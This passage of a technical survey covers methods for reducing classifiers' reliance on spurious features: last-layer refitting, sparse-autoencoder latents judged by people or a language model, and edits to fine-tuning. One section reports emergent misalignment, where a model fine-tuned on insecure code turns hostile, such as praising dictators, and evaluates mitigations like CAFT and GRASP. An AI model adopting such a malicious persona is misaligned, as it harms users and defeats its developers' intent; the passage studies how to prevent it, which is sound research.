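The two-coordinate model shows why the same activations can support both a poor readout and a good one. Take a least-squares readout, whose weights are the inverse covariance matrix of the activations times their covariance with the label. When b equals c in 95% of examples, the average of b·c is 0.9. Each coordinate has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the weights are

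[1.25, 0.9; 0.9, 1.25]⁻¹ (1, 0.9) ∝ (0.44, 0.225) ∝ (4, 2.05)

This readout gives the background about half as much weight as the bird. It is right on 99.6% of agreeing examples and 81% of conflict examples, and averages 98.7%. The e1 readout averages 97.7%, so ordinary training gains one percentage point by using the background, which helps whenever noise obscures the bird.

In balanced data, b has no covariance with c and the off-diagonal entries are zero. The weights are then proportional to (1, 0), and accuracy on conflict examples rises to 97.7% with no change to the activations. If the refitting data are perfectly confounded, the weights are equal and accuracy on conflict examples is 50%. Most held-out sets fall somewhere between these extremes:

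| Share of refitting examples where b = c | Weight on b relative to c | Accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97.7% |
| 80% | 0.17 | 94.9% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 89.9% |
| 95% | 0.51 | 80.8% |
| 99% | 0.85 | 59.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 50.0% |

So far the two directions have been perpendicular. Now tilt b's direction until it makes an angle t with c's, so that b moves the activation along v = (cos t, sin t). A readout that ignores b therefore has weights (sin t, −cos t), perpendicular to v. Its score is then c·sin t plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its accuracy is

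Φ(sin t / 0.5)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 97.7% at 90 degrees, 84% at 30 and 64% at 10. The closer the two directions, the more of the bird signal the readout gives up by ignoring the background.

A refit on balanced data doesn't ignore b completely either. The least-squares weights become proportional to (sin²t + 0.25, −sin t·cos t), which are perpendicular to v only when t is 90 degrees:

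| Angle | Accuracy if the readout ignores b | Balanced refit, agreeing examples | Balanced refit, conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 95.8% | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| 30° | 84.1% | 98.5% | 80.4% |
| 10° | 63.6% | 99.9% | 58.2% |

At 30 degrees, changing b still moves the refitted readout's output 43% as much as changing c does. The refitted readout still uses b because this gives it an average accuracy of about 89% on balanced data, compared with 84% for the readout that ignores b. So even on balanced data, the most accurate linear readout may rely on the correlated feature if the two directions overlap.

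### What the refitted readout still uses

Chew and Wang measured this remaining reliance directly. Like Kirichenko and colleagues, they used images that joined a handwritten digit, the correlated feature, to an object. They replaced each half of the image in turn with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object's share of the total change was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after deep feature reweighting. In a network trained on images where the digit didn't predict the object, the share was 95.6%.

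They traced much of the mixing to an averaging step before the last layer. An image network like ResNet computes a set of grids, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. It then averages each grid into one number, and these numbers make up z. In the ordinarily trained network, the grids as a whole typically responded about equally to the digit and the object, but single places within a grid often responded to only one of them. Averaging combines the two responses, and a new last layer can't separate them again.

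Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the image, and trained these weights together with the last layer on the same balanced data. The object's share rose to 95.2%. Simply retraining more of the network was less effective. The share was 85.7% when the last convolutional layer was also retrained, and 83.0% when an extra layer was added before the readout. Accuracy on conflict examples improved less than reliance did, from 75.6% with deep feature reweighting to 79.0%. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the weighted average was no better than the plain one.

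Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the refit on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. They digitally added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group.

| Test group | Ordinary training | After refitting |
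|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Refitting raised accuracy in the group that was originally worst from 64.4% to 85.8%, but the lowest accuracy after refitting is 77.7%, in a different group. The gain may also have little to do with patches. Before the refit, adding a patch hardly changed accuracy on malignant images, so the low score more likely arose because benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. A balanced refit corrects that imbalance too.

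After the refit, accuracy in both classes was 13 to 18 points higher with a patch than without one, so the readout still responds to patches. It may have learned to distinguish the digitally added patches from the real ones.

Le and colleagues also looked at which coordinates of z the new readout kept. It gave zero weight to 96% of them on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded coordinates responded mainly to patches, and some of those it kept responded only to the lesion. But it also kept coordinates that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The evidence for this comes from heat maps of a few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

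The two features may be better separated in some networks. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (*Complexity Matters*, 2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, with the intended and the correlated feature in different positions. The hidden units divided into two groups, one for each feature, and refitting worked by lowering the weights on the group for the correlated feature. Qiu and colleagues also fitted one readout for each feature in image networks and found that few units had large weights in both.

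This seems to conflict with Chew and Wang's result, since both teams used images that join a digit to an object, but the teams measured different things. Two readouts can favor different units even if most units respond somewhat to both features, so Qiu and colleagues' test can miss mixing that Chew and Wang's replacements detect. Qiu and colleagues also say that their strings keep the features completely separate, which real data may not do.

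### Features missing from the last layer

A refit cannot use an intended feature that the network has failed to learn or has lost before the last layer. Qiu and colleagues calculated how a correlated feature slows learning of the intended one. Let λ be the share of training examples in which the two agree. Once the network makes the best possible use of the correlated feature, the gradient that teaches it the intended feature shrinks by a factor of

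4λ(1 − λ)

This happens because the network already classifies most examples well, so they contribute little to the gradient. The factor is 1 when the features are unrelated, 0.19 when they agree on 95% of examples, and 0 when they are perfectly confounded. The calculation assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. In the experiments with unlimited new examples, networks eventually learned the intended feature even at 99% agreement, but with limited data the delay reduced accuracy.

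If the network computes the intended feature in an earlier layer and then discards it, a readout with access to all the layers could recover it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) joined the activations of every layer into one list, used balanced data to select the most useful entries, then fitted a new linear readout to those. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with refitting the last layer alone on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on HAM10000, a medical dataset (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%).

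The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the selected entries came from late layers, so the last layer had probably lost little information on these datasets. However, Hameed and colleagues found that selection on unbalanced data took more entries from early layers, which they attribute to strong correlated features there.

### Refitting with fewer group labels

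Deep feature reweighting needs to know the group of every held-out example, so someone has to label the background as well as the bird. Several variants avoid this. The simplest balances only the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds. *Automatic feature reweighting*, introduced in 2023, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

(1 / n_y) · exp(−γ·p)

Here n_y is the number of held-out examples with the same label, and p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. At γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. The network often misclassifies conflict examples, so they tend to get large weights. At γ = 0, the formula only balances the classes.

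*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) introduced selective last-layer finetuning, or SELF. Its best version finetunes the last layer on held-out examples where the trained network disagrees with a copy from earlier in training. This version performed nearly as well as deep feature reweighting, but it needed no group labels and used class labels for under 3% of the held-out data. The paper also found that refitting the last layer could help even when the held-out data came from the unbalanced training set, but did not explain why.

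Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in the training and held-out data separately, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. They also trained the ordinary networks on the held-out examples to make the comparison fair. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced.

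Earlier gains on Waterbirds came from refitting on the standard validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they came from comparison with ordinary networks that a poor class-balancing method had weakened. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of automatic feature reweighting to its weights, which in effect give conflict examples a larger share of the refitting data. This agrees with the two-coordinate model, where the refitted readout depends on how often b equals c in that data. MultiNLI is an exception, since worst-group accuracy fell as its groups approached equal size.

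Any variant that uses the network's mistakes to find conflict examples assumes that the correlated feature caused those mistakes. Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption on methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly and then retrains with more weight on the examples the first network got wrong. When the correlated feature was much easier to learn than the intended one, networks learned it first, and their early mistakes identified the conflict examples well.

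When the features were closer in difficulty, the networks learned both at once. The examples that the methods selected then overlapped poorly with the real conflict examples, with fewer than half of the examples in either set appearing in both. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks favor such methods because the correlated features in those benchmarks are unusually easy. This objection doesn't apply to deep feature reweighting, which gets its groups from labels, but it may apply to automatic feature reweighting and SELF.

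These later tests used fairly old networks. Hill and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT, and Chew and Wang used ResNet and similar convolutional networks. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the largest current pretrained models, which may encode the intended feature better but may still not separate it from the correlated one.

### Readouts trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use labels later in the process. Their method, DivDis, first trains several readouts that all fit the training data but behave differently on unlabelled data. It then uses a few labels to choose one of them. The readouts share the rest of the network, which trains along with them to minimize

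Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ D(f_i)

L is the usual classification loss of readout f_i on the labelled training data. I is the mutual information between two readouts' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero if knowing one prediction doesn't help guess the other. D penalises a readout when the frequencies of the classes it predicts differ from the expected ones, which keeps it from giving the same answer to nearly every unlabelled input. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

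Penalizing mutual information works better than simply rewarding disagreement. Two readouts that always give opposite answers disagree completely, but they use the same feature.

In the two-coordinate model, the e1 and e2 readouts fit perfectly confounded training data equally well. If the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled data, the readouts' predictions on it are independent, so the pair has low training loss and no mutual information. A few labelled conflict examples are then enough to choose e1.

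However, the unlabelled data have to be suitable. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses the term *spurious ratio* for the share of examples that a classifier based on the correlated feature labels correctly. Ignoring noise, the mutual information between b and c is 0 bits at a ratio of 0.5, 0.71 bits at 0.95 and 1 bit at 1. It is also 1 bit at a ratio of 0, where the features always conflict. The penalty pushes the readouts away from the pair we want at all of these ratios except 0.5.

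To choose a readout, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled examples by how much the readouts disagree, label the top few and keep the readout that classifies the most of them correctly. They usually used two readouts and 16 labels, though one label was enough for images that joined a digit to a car or truck. Another option is to look at heat maps of the training images and pick the readout that uses the right region. This is easy when the two features occupy separate halves of the image but may be harder elsewhere, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment did little better than guessing when they used such maps.

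On a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, probably because both had learned to use the background. DivDis with four labels also did better than deep feature reweighting with 128. But DivDis had unlabelled images that the other methods lacked, including birds on mismatched backgrounds, so part of its advantage comes from the additional data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), developed at the same time, trains models one after another to disagree on unlabelled data and also reports success under perfect confounding.

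DivDis did much worse on the standard version of CelebA, with 55.0% worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when experimenters used group labels to tune its settings, but only 40.6% when they tuned for average accuracy. Photographs of faces differ in many ways, so the two readouts may have disagreed about something other than the person's sex. Lee and colleagues say that their method suits cases where several functions fit the training data. The conflict examples in standard CelebA already rule out a classifier that uses only the person's sex.

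Each of these methods uses conflict examples, unlike later attempts to train without any. The table leaves out the data used for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods use group labels for tuning, even those that train without them. Lee and colleagues, however, found that they could tune DivDis well on Waterbirds and CelebA using only labelled training data.

| Method | Examples it needs | Labels it needs on them |
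|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training set with conflict examples | Class and group, for every example |
| Deep feature reweighting, including the weighted-average and all-layer variants | Small held-out set with every group | Class and group |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Held-out set with some conflict examples | Class |
| SELF | Held-out set with some conflict examples | Class, for under 3% |
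| DivDis | Unlabelled set in which the two features are roughly unrelated | Class, for a few examples |

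## Finding correlated features nobody has named, 2024 to 2026

LEACE and deep feature reweighting need examples labelled with the background, so someone must first suspect that the model relies on the background. Since 2024, researchers have tried breaking the activations into many small parts without using labels, finding the parts that affect the output, and only then deciding which of those parts should not matter.

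### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*. It has a direction v_i of length 1 and, for each input, a strength f_i that is zero or positive. The autoencoder computes the strengths from the activation z, then builds a copy of the activation from them:

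f = ReLU(W(z − d) + a)

ẑ = d + Σ f_i v_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, a, d and the directions to minimize

|z − ẑ|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second penalizes the latents' total strength, which keeps most of them at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. Neither term uses labels, and the formula doesn't guarantee that a latent will match anything a person would name, such as water, branches or webbed feet in bird photographs.

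Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using about 2 billion tokens of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation had coordinates. The autoencoders' reconstructions missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. They added the difference between each activation and its reconstruction back in, so the model's output stays the same until someone changes a latent.

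Each latent has two directions: the row of W that computes its strength and the direction v_i that it adds to the copy. Fel and colleagues point out that the row of W acts as a filter and v_i as a pattern. The row is therefore better for detecting a feature, and v_i is better for changing how much a model relies on it.

### Ranking latents by their effect

A latent may be active without affecting the classifier's answer. To measure its effect, Marks and colleagues choose a number m that depends on the output, such as the loss on the correct label, and ask how much m would change if the latent's strength were zero. Running the model again for each of tens of thousands of latents would take too long, so they estimate the change from the slope of m:

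effect ≈ −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i

A single backward pass through the model gives this slope for every latent, but the estimate can be poor when the slope changes between f_i and zero. Suppose m = σ(5f_i) and f_i = 1. Setting f_i to zero lowers m from 0.993 to 0.5, a drop of 0.49. But the curve is nearly flat at f_i = 1, so the formula predicts a drop of only 0.03. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slopes at ten equally spaced points from zero up to just below the latent's actual value. Here, that average predicts a drop of 0.55, much closer to the true value.

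### SHIFT: a person judges the latents

The ranking shows which latents a classifier uses, but not which ones it should use. In SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, a person makes that decision:

1. Train a classifier on the confounded data.
2. Estimate each latent's effect on the classifier's loss on the same data, and keep the latents with large effects.
3. Inspect each of these latents, using the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most without it. Decide whether it is relevant to the task.
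4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same confounded data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, the collection of short biographies used in earlier work on erasure. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

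Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents with large effects to be irrelevant. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
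| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing classifies each text only by how closely its activation matches a list of concept vectors. For the two rows with gender labels, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons (single coordinates of the activation) or latents that contributed most to gender accuracy. SHIFT did at least as well as either method without using the gender labels.

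Marks and colleagues had also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Paid raters gave the 30 latents most influential for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons.

SHIFT came within three points of balanced training without any labelled conflict examples. The information those examples would have provided must have come from the sparse autoencoders, which were trained on general text where people of either gender can have either profession, and from the judges, who knew that gender shouldn't matter. But the judges had built the confound themselves, so the experiment does not show that a person would notice an unfamiliar one. It also covers only one small model and one pair of professions.

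### A language model judges chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues used a language model as the judge, in a medical task where the correlated feature is a well-known problem. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease.

They took X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and built a training set of 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination. RAD-DINO, an image network for X-rays, turned each picture into 768 numbers. They kept RAD-DINO frozen and trained only a linear readout, as follows:

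1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO's activations.
2. Keep the 120 latents that best separate collapsed lungs from the rest in the confounded training images.
3. For each of these latents, show the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. Ask for a score from 0 to 10 for how spurious the latent is, and keep latents that score at least 8.
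4. Rank another 600 X-rays by how strongly they activate the chosen latents. Within each diagnosis, pair images from the top 40% with images from the bottom 40%. The average difference between their activations gives one direction, and the main ways in which the differences vary give more.
5. Train the readout with a penalty for relying on these directions.

They tried two prompts. In the first, they wrote that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, and asked how clearly each latent marked a tube or line. In the second, they described spurious cues only in general terms, without mentioning drains. The first prompt yielded 24 latents and the second 38, with 18 in common. The second also yielded latents for electrodes, text printed on the image and image borders.

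Ordinary training reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training the same readout on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several settings that used the language model's choices matched or exceeded that second figure, and the two prompts performed similarly. Fel and colleagues also calculated a drain direction from labelled images. About 98% of its length lay within the directions from either prompt, so the language model had found the drain even when nobody named it.

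The experiment used drain labels, although the language model didn't have them. The 600 X-rays in step 4 were balanced by diagnosis and drain, which matters because the method compares images with the same diagnosis. If every collapsed lung had come with a drain, the top and bottom 40% would have differed in something else. Fel and colleagues also used 100 validation patients, balanced across drain status, to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions. The result is good evidence that a language model can recognize a spurious latent, but not that the whole procedure works without drain labels.

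The test set is also too small for fine comparisons. With 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging over three training runs does not remove this uncertainty, because every run used the same test patients. A small lead over balanced training could easily be due to chance. If the lead is real, Fel and colleagues suggest that it could arise because drains vary in position and shape, or because the chosen latents also cover other confounds.

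### When one latent carries two features

A person or a language model can distinguish the drain from the disease only if the dictionary represents them separately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, because mixing makes its copy of the model's activations more accurate.

One of their examples can be calculated by hand. Let e1 be the direction for a collapsed lung and e2 a perpendicular direction for a drain. Suppose 30% of images show only a collapsed lung, 10% show both, and the rest show neither. The dictionary has one latent, with direction v and strength ⟨z, v⟩.

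If v = e1, the copy is perfect except that it leaves out the drain in 10% of images, so the average squared error is 0.10. If v tilts towards e2 by an angle θ, the average error is

0.3·sin²θ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest, at 0.07, at about 17 degrees, so the best direction is (0.96, 0.29). A judge would probably call this a "collapsed lung" latent and keep it, although adding a drain raises its strength by 0.29. Removing the latent would delete most of the information about the lung.

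In this example, a drain appears only with a collapsed lung, but Chanin and colleagues found the same mixing in features that were merely correlated. A strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent the mixing when the correlation was positive, but it didn't help when the correlation was negative and the latent contained a negative amount of the other feature. When the dictionary had enough latents for both correlated features, it learned them correctly.

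Adding latents to a sparse autoencoder causes another problem when one feature appears only with another. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of latents for "starts with S" and for the word "short". Because "short" always starts with S, its latent can include the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off for that word.

The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents two features that occur together. For example, an image with a collapsed lung and a drain has activation e1 + e2. Two separate latents would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with direction (e1 + e2)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with a strength of only 1.41. The "collapsed lung" latent then stays off whenever there is a drain. A judge who removed the "drain" latent would also remove the evidence of the collapsed lung from those images.

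The same arithmetic applies to perfect confounding, where two features always occur together in the autoencoder's training data. However large the dictionary is, one latent for the pair incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels to separate the features, but it does need examples in which one occurs without the other.

Chanin and colleagues looked for mixing in language models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to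 links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. But each smaller group acts as a narrow dictionary, so it mixes correlated features more. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight, which improved several benchmark scores but did not eliminate absorption or mixing.

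Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared sparse autoencoder latents with the original neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation. About 38% appeared in all four lists. The overlap was about 18% with a dictionary of 16,000 latents, and lower still with 65,000.

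Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to suppress one concept without harming the others. When they reduced each activation according to how strongly it indicated the concept, latents gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the chosen units to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40. SHIFT also sets latents to zero, but on the biographies this worked much better than setting neurons to zero. Part of the difference may be that Marks and colleagues chose units by their effect on the output, while Fereidouni and colleagues chose those with high average activation.

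### Comparisons with simpler methods

If sparse autoencoders separate features well, their latents should make good inputs for a probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on many datasets, including difficult cases where a good dictionary should help most. The advantages reported in earlier work disappeared against stronger baselines, and latents were often unreliable when the test data differed from the training data. Chanin and colleagues summarize the finding by saying that latents did worse than simple linear probes, even when the probes had very few training examples. They suspect that mixing of features is one reason.

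According to the study, probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Newer autoencoders also did slightly better. The comparison is less damaging to autoencoders when the correlated feature is unnamed, because a probe needs labels and nobody can label a feature they haven't thought of. Once someone has named the feature and labelled some examples, though, these results favor a simple probe or a difference of means.

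### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Even a latent that clearly separates two classes may do so by something other than the intended feature. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that represent good reasoning. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, then trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions.

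They used a silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separated. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are well separated. Using all 16,384 latents, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they selected the latents that best separated the groups and compressed their values with a standard plotting method. Choosing latents that separate the groups makes a high score likely, so the score alone is weak evidence about reasoning.

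Most of the separation seemed to reflect whether the solution was complete. Of the high-reward texts, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts. A classifier that used only a text's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section ended properly reached an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out texts.

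Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. None of its latents separated the groups well enough to pass the selection threshold. They conclude that the 0.79 mostly reflects fitting to this particular set of solutions. The study is small, uses single runs, and doesn't test whether changing a latent changes the model's reasoning. But the same problem of fitting to particular data affects the 120 latents that Fel and colleagues selected for their association with the diagnosis, which is why they needed a judge.

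### Shortcuts written as rules

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for correlated features in the text itself and then edit the text to test whether a classifier relies on them:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a short rule that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
2. The rules run on the training data. A pattern survives if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
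3. Among examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, the classifier must choose the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern and preserves the meaning. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
5. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by a reliable and large enough amount, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.

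The edited text is a counterfactual input, like a photograph of the same bird on a new background. It tests reliance directly, so researchers don't have to find a direction in the activations or assume that the features are separate there.

On MNLI, the process produced ten patterns, including overlapping words and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of the associated label tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it.

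Classifiers of film reviews provided a check. Many words were strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, but removing any of the 13 patterns tested while keeping the meaning had no significant effect. We'd expect this if the classifiers responded to the sentiment of the whole review.

Confirmed rules can also replace the group labels in deep feature reweighting. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%; Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with human labels. The rules covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups but missed "male" and "female". On MNLI, refitting BERT's last layer with the rules lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make the model more robust.

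The edits can also change a text's correct label, although 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved it in a check. When several patterns occurred in one text, the edits usually removed them together, so the measured effect may exaggerate each pattern's importance. The method can't find features that no simple rule can express, such as a writing style or an agreeable tone. Step 3 has no examples to work with under perfect confounding, when every text that contains the pattern has the associated label.

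## Changing reliance during training, 2025 to 2026

Once researchers have found a direction for an unwanted feature, they can use it during training. Deep feature reweighting can only reuse what the network has already encoded, while training can also strengthen the intended feature. However, training can move the unwanted feature to a different direction.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure code and found that it also became hostile on unrelated topics, for example by praising dictators. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as confounding. Every training example combines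 the task, writing insecure code, with the persona of a malicious author, so the data don't show which of the two the model should learn.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, each activation becomes

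z_new = z − V Vᵀz

A linear readout with weights w shows why this can work. Once a single direction v is projected out of the activation, the component of w along v no longer affects the output. Fel and colleagues point out that this component therefore gets no gradient and keeps its starting value. A readout that did not use v before fine-tuning will still not use it afterwards, even without the projection.

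CAFT has two versions. One takes its candidate directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and the other from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In both, someone has to identify the directions that represent the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list these results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure completions of new coding tasks |
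|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with latents | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Insecure code is the intended task here, so a high figure in the last column is good. The version that used principal components removed most of the misalignment and kept 83% of what fine-tuning had taught, while the version that used latents kept 88% but removed less than half of the misalignment. The middle column counts only coherent answers. Including incoherent ones raises the figure for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0% to 59.1%, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

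In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the same operation on a different, 14-billion-parameter model. To find the directions, Nadaf ran identical answers through the model under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and compared the activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. This may be unavoidable if that behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, is itself a form of recklessness.

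*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines a simpler remedy than CAFT, stopping fine-tuning early. On average, models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. The paper rates CAFT's trade-off between task performance and misalignment as better, but notes that CAFT requires interpretability work on each new model to choose the directions.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a penalty instead of deletion. It compares a model's latents before and after fine-tuning that causes misalignment, and selects those that can induce or repair misalignment when changed. It then repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty on unwanted shifts in these latents from their original values. The choice of latents matters. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking latents for artifacts in the data improved a medical language model's predictions, while blocking the same number of latents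 related to mortality made them worse.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can add

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation deletes information the pretrained model may need for the task. Their own method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and limits how the weights can change:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the change from the original weights. This is a matrix p qᵀ, where q is a direction in the layer's input and p a direction in its output, both of length 1.
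3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again. At every step, remove this pattern from the gradient G:

G_new = G − ⟨G, p qᵀ⟩ p qᵀ

The method does not require labels for the unwanted feature. It assumes that this feature changes the weights in one consistent way across all examples, while the task changes them in many different ways. Insecure code fits this assumption fairly well, because there are many kinds of vulnerability. On a simple task, the strongest pattern in the weight changes might come from the task itself.

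On the insecure-code data, GRASP eliminated misalignment, and the model still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of new tasks after three passes through the data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried the same gradient edit with a difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model encoding the persona along new directions.

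They then fine-tuned a much smaller model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 1.3% when they ablated activations during training, and to 0.5% with GRASP. With about 800 answers per method, the difference between ablation and GRASP is about six answers.

Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the weight gradient and found no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the edit. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GRASP results, because Nadaf took the directions from activations, whereas GRASP takes its pattern from the change in the weights. But it shows that a direction that works for editing activations may not work for editing gradients.

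### A penalty on reliance

Fel and colleagues penalize the model for using a direction but do not delete it. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their results come from the company's own preprint. Their training loss is

task loss + λ · average of ν²

where ν measures how strongly the direction v affects the readout's output s(z), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested several definitions of ν, including these three:

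- **Gradient:** ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along v.
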